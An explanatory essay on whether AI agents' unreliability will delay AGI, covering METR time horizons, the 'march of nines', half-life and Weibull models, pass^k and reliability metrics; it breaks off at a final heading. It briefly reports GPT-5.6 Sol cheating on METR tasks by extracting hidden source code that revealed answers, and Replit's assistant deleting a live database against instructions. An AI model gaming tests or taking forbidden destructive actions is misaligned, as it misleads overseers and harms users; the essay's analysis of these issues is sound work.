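Programming provides the best test of a forecast about reliability. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin attributes the change to ordinary progress in training, which made errors at each step rare enough that handing over a well-specified task became faster than doing it oneself. Altman's agents had been late because they were too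 unreliable to use, but in programming the delay was closer to one year than to ten. In that case, though, computers could test the code and users remained on hand to correct it.

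## The argument that unreliability will delay AGI

AI agents were late to become useful in programming because they made too many mistakes, but the delay was short. Critics of short timelines expect the same problem to hold AI back for much longer in other office work. Their reliability bottleneck argument has four premises, and different evidence would refute each one.

1. AI can replace skilled people only if it succeeds almost every time, or knows when it is going to fail. This is false if companies can replace staff with AI that still makes frequent mistakes without noticing them.
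2. Present systems fall well short of that standard. This is false if AI can repeat ordinary, messy work many times and get it right on nearly every attempt.
3. Reliability improves more slowly than capability. This is false if the time between AI first managing a kind of task and doing it almost every time is constant or shrinking.
4. Forecasts of early AGI extrapolate capability. This is false if the forecasters already count the cost of errors.
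5. Therefore, AGI will arrive later than those forecasts say.

The size of the delay depends mostly on whether reliability improves more slowly than capability. If reliability lags capability by a fixed interval, forecasters can add that interval to their dates, but if the lag grows, the delay could be very long. METR's 80% time horizons have doubled almost as fast as its 50% horizons, which suggests a fixed lag, though 80% success is far short of "almost every time".

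Even if all four premises are true, the forecast dates may not be too early. Most recent forecasts underestimated how fast capability would grow, and that error could offset some or all of the delay from unreliability.

### Why 90% success is not enough

Programmers often run into this problem with their own tools. A tool that works 90% of the time has a 59% chance of working five times in a row, so it can easily get through a demonstration, especially if the presenter chooses the examples. If the same tool runs a thousand times overnight, about a hundred of the results will be wrong. If the tool reports its failures, someone can redo those hundred by hand and the tool still saves a lot of work, but if the failures look like successes, someone has to check all thousand results.

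Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, calls the road from demonstration to product a "march of nines". In *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel from October 2025, he counts 90% success as the first nine, 99% as the second and 99.9% as the third. In general:

number of nines = −log₁₀(failure rate)

Karpathy claims that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the beginning. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time today would reach 99.9% in three to five years.

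Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, later nines will take less time if effort grows. Suppose one nine takes a year at today's level of effort, and effort doubles every year because companies add researchers, computing power and help from AI. Three nines would then take 1.6 years instead of three, and five would take 2.2 years instead of five. The march of nines therefore implies a long delay only if effort grows slowly. It is also a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience, and nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

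The number of nines also depends on the unit of work. According to the driverless taxi company Waymo, human drivers in the areas it serves have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. That is more than five nines per mile. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has a 96% chance of avoiding an injury crash that year, which is between one and two nines. A claim that a job requires "four nines" is meaningless without a unit, such as per action, per task or per year.

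Fortune (2025) reports that Karpathy considered his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. The march of nines was only one of his reasons. He told Patel that agents also couldn't learn continually or use computers well, and that he expected roughly a decade based on his 15 years in the field.

Karpathy's view of agents changed within months. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. He still advised people to "watch them like a hawk" on code that matters. The agents now made fewer simple syntax errors and more "subtle conceptual errors", which are harder to spot. Agents had become very useful to him before they were reliable enough to work unsupervised. His experience is evidence against the view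 that unreliable AI has little value, but it is compatible with the claim that *replacing* a programmer requires much more reliability.

### Why reliability might stay behind

The most detailed version of the argument is Nathan Witkin's *AI's Reliability Gap* (June 2026). Witkin asks why such capable systems have had so little visible effect on the economy. Witkin partly accepts the common answer that companies need years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity, but points out that software developers have already reorganised their work and still show only modest gains in finished products. Witkin attributes much of the shortfall to unreliability, which was the most common worry about AI in an Anthropic survey of 81,000 people.

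As evidence that AI is unreliable now, Witkin lists ten recent benchmarks, most of them built around realistic work, on which no model scores close to 90%. But benchmark designers usually choose tasks that are hard for current models, so we can't tell from ten low scores what share of office work is beyond AI. Most of the scores are also averages, which are a poor measure of consistency, though some of the benchmarks do repeat each task.

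Witkin thinks forecasters miss the problem because of a "capability streetlight". The phrase refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Researchers mostly build benchmarks from isolated, well-defined tasks that a program can score. These tasks are also the easiest for companies to train models on, so progress on them is faster than on work that involves ambiguity, unwritten knowledge and other people.

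Witkin's main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses each model's best score on a benchmark across test settings. None of its benchmarks measures whether a model succeeds every time, and Witkin would like a similar index for reliability. This criticism is fair and applies to any forecast that treats a certain ECI score as AGI.

The claim that AI will *stay* unreliable is harder to defend, and Witkin concedes that nobody can defend it "with any real confidence". The essay offers several reasons to expect it anyway:

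- Witkin estimates that effective compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2022, yet AI is still unreliable, and this growth may soon slow.
- Reinforcement learning needs a clear definition of success, which much work outside mathematics and programming lacks. Two customers may even want different things from the same task.
- Businesses keep changing. A clever person can learn a new task in hours or days, but teaching it to a model may take months and millions of dollars, and by then the task may have changed.
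- Cheaper open models could take customers from the leading companies, and governments could restrict access to the strongest models. In June the US government had just suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The points about computing power, money and governments apply to capability as much as to reliability, so they don't show that one will improve more slowly than the other. The worry about government restrictions is also partly out of date, since Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. The points about training are stronger, because they explain why AI might keep improving at work that can be checked and fall further behind at everything else.

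Witkin also notes that scores on two benchmarks, one of customer support for a bank and one of factual accuracy, have risen less than scores on a broad index of AI capability. But both benchmarks report average success rates, the same kind of number Witkin criticises in the ECI. The comparison therefore suggests that AI improves more slowly at some kinds of work than at others. It doesn't show that consistency improves more slowly than average performance on the same work. Gains on different benchmarks are also hard to compare, because a few points can be a large improvement on one and a small improvement on another.

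AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so slow progress at messy work would delay it whether the cause is inconsistency or missing skills. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

People who expect unreliability to delay AGI usually point to self-driving cars. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same comparison in a 2023 interview with Patel. He said that a Tesla seemed able to do everything but still had a long way to go in reliability, and that language models might be in a similar position.

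Karpathy traces the first demonstrations of self-driving to a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of its cars, which drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The public service therefore opened about six years after Karpathy's ride and eleven years after the project started.

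By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company publishes these crash rates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human rates are for passenger vehicles in the same cities, and Waymo adjusts them for where its own cars drive most. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists, because people don't report all their crashes.

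Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. IIHS researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and excluded crashes too minor for a person to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall result ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The institute's president described the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

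Unreliability delayed self-driving cars for years before engineers overcame it, at least within certain areas. According to IIHS, no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. This precedent supports the idea that unreliability will delay AGI for a long time, but not that AI can never become reliable enough.

Waymo's cars can also still ask remote workers for help, for example when unsure which lane to take. Karpathy said of the driver that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. It is valuable for AI to recognise its own limits, because a car that stops and asks for help can carry passengers long before it can handle every situation alone.

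Unreliability doesn't fully explain why driverless cars have spread slowly since 2020. Karpathy argued in 2025 that they were still uneconomical. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo has still grown quickly, and the cumulative miles covered by its safety updates rose from 170 million in March 2026 to 271 million in September.

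### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

The most obvious difference is how much harm a mistake can do. A car can kill someone, while a bad paragraph in a report usually wastes a few minutes. Karpathy thinks serious software is more like driving than people assume, because one error can expose the personal data of millions. Patel added that an agent writes code so quickly that it could produce seven years' worth of human work, including the mistakes, in much less time.

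However, an agent can often try again after it fails. A car can't undo a collision, but a company can test a program that an agent writes before anyone uses it, and throw it away if it fails. This doesn't help with actions that take effect at once, such as sending a payment or deleting records, unless someone approves them first.

Software is also much easier to change and copy. Each new driverless taxi needs another car full of sensors, while running another copy of a model costs comparatively little. Karpathy granted that anything purely digital is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. A car also must react immediately, which limits the size of the model it can use, whereas an office agent can spend an hour on a problem.

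Patel also objected that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense. Language models already have a good deal of both, he said, so moving them into a new profession might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because the models still had many gaps and nobody knew how much they could do without further work.

The short delay in programming is probably a better guide than the long delay in driving for work that is easy to test and redo, while driving is the closer precedent for work in which a single error does serious damage and is hard to reverse. AGI has to do both kinds of work, so a fast rollout in software would not settle whether unreliability will delay it. But AI can start on office work of the second kind with a person approving the risky steps, much as Waymo began with people behind the wheel.

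### Human workers also make mistakes

Human workers also fail. METR's paid professionals failed in about half of their attempts at tasks longer than a minute, so requiring AI to succeed "almost every time" is too strict as a general standard. AI needs to do about as well as the people it would replace, and its errors must be no harder to catch and no more damaging than theirs.

Organisations already have ways to manage human error. One reader replied to Witkin that the software industry consists largely of testing and review, which reduce mistakes to an acceptable level without eliminating them. Different models could write specifications, write code, test it and review it. They might be worse than good engineers at each job but make up for it by working faster. The reader thought the remaining obstacle was price, since unlimited use of AI could easily double the cost of employing a developer.

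This is a good reply to the claim that each AI system must be nearly perfect, because only the finished work needs to be that reliable. If a system succeeds 90% of the time and a reviewer catches and corrects nine in ten of its errors, the success rate rises to 99% without any improvement in the original system.

But organisations manage human error partly because people often know when a task is beyond them and ask a colleague. Karpathy complained in early 2026 that agents acted on wrong assumptions without checking them or asking for clarification. Human colleagues also tend to make different mistakes, whereas two copies of a model may overlook the same one. The reader's proposal, which uses different models with little shared context, works only if those models make different mistakes.

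### Three conclusions that people run together

Unreliability could delay AGI itself, the economic effects of AGI, or the automation of AI research. These delays affect different forecasts, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

| Conclusion | What must be true | Forecasts affected |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives later | AI passes the usual capability thresholds long before it is consistent enough to match skilled people | Thresholds in effective compute, ECI scores or 50% time horizons |
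| AGI arrives on time, but its economic effects come later | Companies take years to trust it, insure it and reorganise around it | GDP, employment and, to some extent, revenue |
| AI research takes longer to automate | Researchers spend much of the time AI saves them on finding and fixing its mistakes | Coding uplift, the AI Futures Model and any other forecast in which AI speeds up its own development |

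The argument is harder to apply to expert surveys. Respondents who imagined a machine that does every task "better" may already have allowed for reliability, and the dates they gave don't show whether they did.

Witkin's evidence about the economy mainly supports a delay in economic effects. Such a delay is possible even if AGI is a year away, so weak productivity figures are little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Witkin concludes that AI probably won't displace most office workers in the foreseeable future, and that AI unable to do this certainly couldn't take over the world. The second conclusion doesn't account for the possibility that AI speeds up AI research first, while most other employers still find it too unreliable.

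Short timelines depend mostly on this possibility, and AI research tolerates mistakes better than most work. A failed experiment wastes computing time but doesn't harm customers, and tests reveal many errors. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, which suggests that AI can speed up research considerably while people still check its work.

Removing those people is harder. An agent that misreads an experiment can send a project in the wrong direction for weeks, which resembles Halstead's worry that AI's judgement will improve more slowly than its technical skill. If checking always takes people a tenth of the original working time, uplift can't pass 10. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be at most about 3.5 times as fast as without AI, for the same research compute. Under that limit AI research would never be fully automated,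 but it could still be fast enough to make AI reliable sooner.

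## How success falls with task length, and how far a stricter standard moves the date

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because a long task gives it more chances to make one. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent must get all n steps right, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time.

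Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known version of this argument in a March 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A language model is autoregressive because it writes one token at a time, basing each on the ones before it. If each token has some chance of taking the answer off course, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The argument assumes that errors are equally likely at every step and independent, and that the model never recovers from one.

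### The same formula, turned round

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions but ask how many steps a model can complete before its success rate falls to a chosen level s:

steps = ln s ÷ ln p

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
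| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a benchmark of single steps, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially while scores on short questions hardly change.

Karpathy's march of nines describes the same process. If each nine takes the same amount of time, task length grows exponentially, by a factor of ten per nine. At METR's old doubling time of seven months, a tenfold increase takes 23 months, which is within the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy remembered from Tesla. At a doubling time of four months, it takes 13 months. People who cite the march of nines and people who extrapolate time horizons may therefore agree about the pace and disagree only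 about how many nines AGI needs.

### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out any working.

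All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the models made more mistakes as the task went on. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

One possible cause was the growing length of the conversation. To separate its effect from that of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Very large models coped well with a long, error-free history, but they still did worse when the history contained mistakes. This is likely because models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so they tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

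Reasoning models didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do many more additions in a single reply. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the constant-error formula, these counts correspond to per-step success rates of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, a difference that few benchmarks would detect.

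But reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B chains of 24 and 48 arithmetic steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chain but 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model did even worse when Zhao doubled its chains from 48 steps to 96. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Multiplying success rates from short tasks can therefore overstate how well an agent does on long ones.

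However, these arithmetic tasks don't test the main weakness in LeCun's argument, which is that a model may be able to correct its mistakes. A single mistake spoils the total, and the scoring gives no credit for noticing it later. A programming agent can run its code, see an error message and fix the bug, so a mistake at one step doesn't have to ruin the task.

### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to METR's measure of task length. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

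success = 2^(−t ÷ h50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent with a one-day horizon can't do a two-day project by working for two days.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times. An agent with a 12-hour half-life can do tasks of nearly four hours at 80% success, but only ten-minute tasks at 99%.

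At the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, Ord calculated that AI would reach any given task length at 80% success about a year after reaching it at 50%, and at 99% about four years after. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, added about two more years. The model also explains why METR found nearly equal doubling times at 50% and 80%, since halving the failure rate per minute doubles the horizon at every success rate.

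People's success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight times the 1.5-hour half-life, so the prediction is only 0.4% and the gap is larger than he says. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may mix people of different ability.

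### Why agents are less reliable on short tasks than the half-life predicts

If an agent's chance of success halved with each fixed increase in task length, its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collects the horizons from METR's data file, which includes a small correction that METR made in March 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Times shorter |
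|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

All six models have a wider gap than the half-life predicts. They fail more often than it predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and less often on longer ones.

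One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem or corrected its early mistakes. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this explanation and gave up the constant failure rate. He had seen a reanalysis that fitted METR's results with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

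success = 2^(−(t ÷ h50)^k)

This is the half-life model when k is 1, but the failure rate falls over time if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

But the same curve can arise if tasks simply differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Its failure rate never falls during any task, yet its 50% horizon over all tasks is 3.6 hours and its 80% horizon is 42 minutes, about five times shorter. This happens because the difficult tasks lower its overall success rate even at short lengths, while the easy ones raise it at long lengths.

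Zhao proves that success rates at different task lengths are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the curves METR usually finds. Repeated attempts at the same task help, because if tasks differ a great deal, an agent should tend to get the same result each time.

This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon on every attempt and never passed another third. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the attempts were independent.

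Zhao found no evidence in the repeated attempts that failure rates fall during a task, and for some leading models they seemed to rise. The apparent rise depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one, which was false in Zhao's own arithmetic experiment. Differences between tasks are therefore the better-supported explanation for the wide gap. Agents do correct mistakes, but this may reduce failures at every task length without changing the shape of the curve.

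The explanation matters to employers because, in the example above, one who can recognise the easy tasks can give the agent 26-minute jobs at 99% success, while one who can't has to keep jobs under two minutes. AGI has to do the difficult half as well, where the agent's 99% horizon is only 52 seconds.

How quickly performance falls with task length also depends on the field. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, giving partial credit for unfinished work. Between tasks of under five minutes and tasks of over two hours, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A delay calculated from software tasks may therefore be quite wrong for other office work.

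### Converting a success rate into months

A stricter standard shortens an agent's horizon, and the horizon then needs time to grow back. If horizons at all success rates double at the same pace, the delay is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(h50 ÷ horizon at the required success rate)

The half-life gives one estimate of the shorter horizon. METR's logistic curve gives another:

horizon at success rate s = h50 ÷ (s ÷ (1 − s))^(1/b)

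The steepness b can be calculated from a model's 50% and 80% horizons. It is about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8 for Mythos Preview. The table gives the delay in months relative to a 50% standard, assuming a doubling time of four months.

| Required success rate | Half-life | Logistic, Mythos Preview | Logistic, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 90% | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| 95% | 15 | 21 | 29 |
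| 99% | 24 | 33 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 38 | 50 | 67 |

Estimates of the delay for 99% success range from two years to almost four, even though they all use the same doubling time. Most of METR's data lie far from 99%, so small differences between the fitted curves become large there. Ord, who calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate, although the two fit the data about equally well. That factor of twenty adds 17 months to the delay. If both curves have to pass through Opus 4.6's two horizons, the difference shrinks to about six months, so the method of fitting matters too.

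With the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, the delays are slightly shorter. A 99% standard then delays the date by 22 months under the half-life model, 30 under the Mythos curve and 40 under the Opus curve. GPT-6 Astra's 99% horizon could be from about one minute to 35 minutes, because its 40-hour figure comes without a published 80% horizon.

If automating research requires a 50% chance of completing a year-long project, the trend reaches that point in the middle of 2028. Requiring 80% moves the date to the first half of 2029 or slightly later. Requiring 99% moves it to somewhere between mid-2030 and the end of 2031. At the old seven-month doubling time, the 50% date is early 2030 and the 99% date falls between 2033 and 2036. A stricter standard therefore delays the date by much more if progress is slow.

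Requiring an agent to succeed consistently delays the date less than requiring 99% success. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of its attempts. This length is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, a delay of five months at four months per doubling. The delay is short because an agent that can do a task at all can often do it every time. Most of the delay in the table comes from tasks that the agent can't yet do.

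### Nobody has measured a 99% horizon

All the 99% figures above are extrapolations. METR explains that a direct measurement would need many more tasks, including very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. Even a model that never failed would have to pass about 300 independent tasks of similar length to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 99%. METR's whole set has 228 tasks of all lengths. A few broken tasks could also badly distort the result, because even a perfect model would fail them. Kwa and colleagues considered their data too limited to estimate even a 95% horizon.

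The extrapolation can go badly wrong, as it does when applied to people. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and Ord's k of 0.37, the Weibull formula gives people a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. Skilled programmers are obviously more reliable than that. The curve combines people with different skills, counts attempts they gave up on, and extends the resulting pattern to tasks far shorter than any METR timed. The 99% horizons estimated for AI agents could be too low for similar reasons.

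Estimates of the 99% horizon could also be too high. The logistic, half-life and Weibull curves all assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If an agent instead misreads 2% of instructions even on the shortest tasks, it has no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon grows. Developers would have to reduce that 2% separately, and the formula for the delay would not apply.

Employers don't get 99% success from people on year-long projects either, so that standard makes more sense for short, frequent tasks, such as processing an invoice. For these tasks, the delay is the time AI takes to go from succeeding half the time to succeeding 99% of the time. For many of them, much of that time has already passed.

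### Whether the delay stays the same

The main disagreement is about whether stricter horizons keep pace with the 50% horizon. If they do, a stricter standard adds the same delay whatever the length of the task. If they grow more slowly, the delay increases with the length:

delay = r × T(strict) + n × (T(strict) − T(50%))

Here T is the doubling time at each standard, r is how many doublings the stricter horizon is behind the 50% horizon today, and n is how many more doublings the 50% horizon needs to reach the target.

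Suppose the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and the 80% horizon starts 2.5 doublings behind it, which is the gap for Mythos Preview. If both grow equally fast, the 80% horizon reaches any target length nine months after the 50% horizon does. If the 80% horizon doubles every five months instead, the delay is 20 months for a year-long task and 25 months for a ten-year one. If it doubles every seven months, the delay is three years even for the year-long task.

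METR says the trends in task length at 50% and 80% success are "very similar" and expects the same at higher success rates. The evidence for this was good up to early 2025, because the two task lengths doubled at almost the same rate, but it has been less clear since then.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, its 50% horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon was only 6% longer. Some readers discussing *METR Time Horizons* saw this as a break from the past, when the two horizons had "moved in lockstep". Others suspected that measurement noise had inflated the 50% figure. The gap returned to its usual size with Mythos Preview two months later, which supports the noise explanation.

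Over a longer period, the 80% horizon has grown slightly more slowly than the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Between that model and Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon doubled 4.1 times and the 80% horizon 3.6 times. If that difference continued, requiring 80% success would delay a year-long horizon by 13 months instead of nine.

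Even this small difference may not be real. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, and the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, a range of two doublings. METR also reads both horizons off the same curve, so they aren't separate measurements. The data so far fit a delay at 80% that is constant or grows slowly, but they don't rule out a faster divergence at 99% or a convergence.

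Cheating makes recent models harder to compare. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest is the most relevant for reliability, since an agent that fakes a result hasn't done the work. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take about 18 months.

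### Greenblatt's forecast already uses 80%

Some well-known forecasts use a stricter standard than the 50% horizon. Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of one year for an Automated Coder, and in August 2025 Greenblatt asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month. Other forecasts do use the 50% horizon, and critics who say that forecasters ignore reliability can fairly point to those.

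GPT-5's 80% horizon was then 25 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 400 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 8.6 times to reach it. Greenblatt expected each doubling to take about 170 days, which put the milestone four years away, in 2029. The same calculation with a 50% standard gives 2.9 years, so the stricter standard added about 14 months.

He expected AI to need about two more years after the milestone to automate research engineering, the programming and experimental work in AI research, and then perhaps another 3 to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. He gave a 15% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 and a 45% chance by the start of 2033.

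Progress has since been faster than Greenblatt assumed. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026, which is 5.7 doublings short of one month. If the horizon doubles every 170 days, it reaches one month at the end of 2028. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it gets there around the start of 2028. Greenblatt had given only a 25% chance of that happening by then.

Anyone who thinks 80% is too low needs to add only the time it takes to get from 80% to the required rate. With a four-month doubling time, going from 80% to 99% takes 18 months under the half-life model, 23 under the Mythos curve and 31 under the Opus curve. Adding this time to Greenblatt's forecast would count some of it twice, because he already allows two years between success on month-long benchmark tasks and the automation of research engineering, and those years include some of the time AI would need to become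 more reliable. At his 170-day doubling time, the half-life model gives 25 months for the step from 80% to 99%, about the same as his two years. Those two years also have to cover messier work and missing skills, so they may be too short.

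## Measuring reliability separately from capability

METR reads its 50% and 80% horizons off a single fitted curve, so comparing the two can't independently show whether reliability improves more slowly than capability. Testing this directly requires running models on the same tasks repeatedly and recording how they fail as well as how often. Several groups published such tests in 2026.

### Counting repeated attempts

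Most benchmark scores are pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Two other measures use k attempts: pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, four attempts give:

pass@4 = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ = 41%

Someone looking for a mathematical proof can throw away failed attempts, so pass@k is the relevant figure. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds needs a high pass^k, because every attempt affects a customer.

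The calculation assumes an 80% chance of success on every task. If the agent always fails the same fifth of the tasks and passes the rest, its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%. For an agent that averages 80% across a benchmark, pass^4 can range from 41% to 80%. A value closer to 41% means that the agent's failures vary more from one attempt to the next.

The benchmark tau-bench, which simulates customer service, introduced pass^k in 2024. Khanal and colleagues cite its result for OpenAI's GPT-4o on retail tasks, where the success rate was 61% for a single attempt and 25% for succeeding on all eight attempts. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only 2% of the time, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. The gap between single and repeated success has persisted in later models, and Princeton's *AI Agent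 Reliability Tracker* describes the difference between pass@k and pass^k as "substantial across all models".

### Four dimensions of reliability

A low pass^k doesn't show whether the agent's failures were harmless or whether the agent predicted them. To capture both, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

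**Consistency** compares five runs of the same task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of them, then:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it. Four successes in five attempts score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The researchers average this score with two others, which measure how similar the agent's actions were and how much its costs varied.

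**Robustness** is accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 70% to 63% scores 0.9. The researchers created disturbances by making tools fail at random, changing the format of data, and rewording each instruction in five ways.

**Predictability** is scored using the agent's own estimate, after each task, of how likely it is to have succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that estimate and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent reports 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. The researchers also measure calibration, which is how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination, which is whether its confidence is higher on the tasks where it succeeds. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task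 and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check.

**Safety** is 1 minus the product of the chance that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations. A second model checks the record of each run for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount. An agent that breaks rules in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average can hide a rare disaster. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

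### What fifteen models scored

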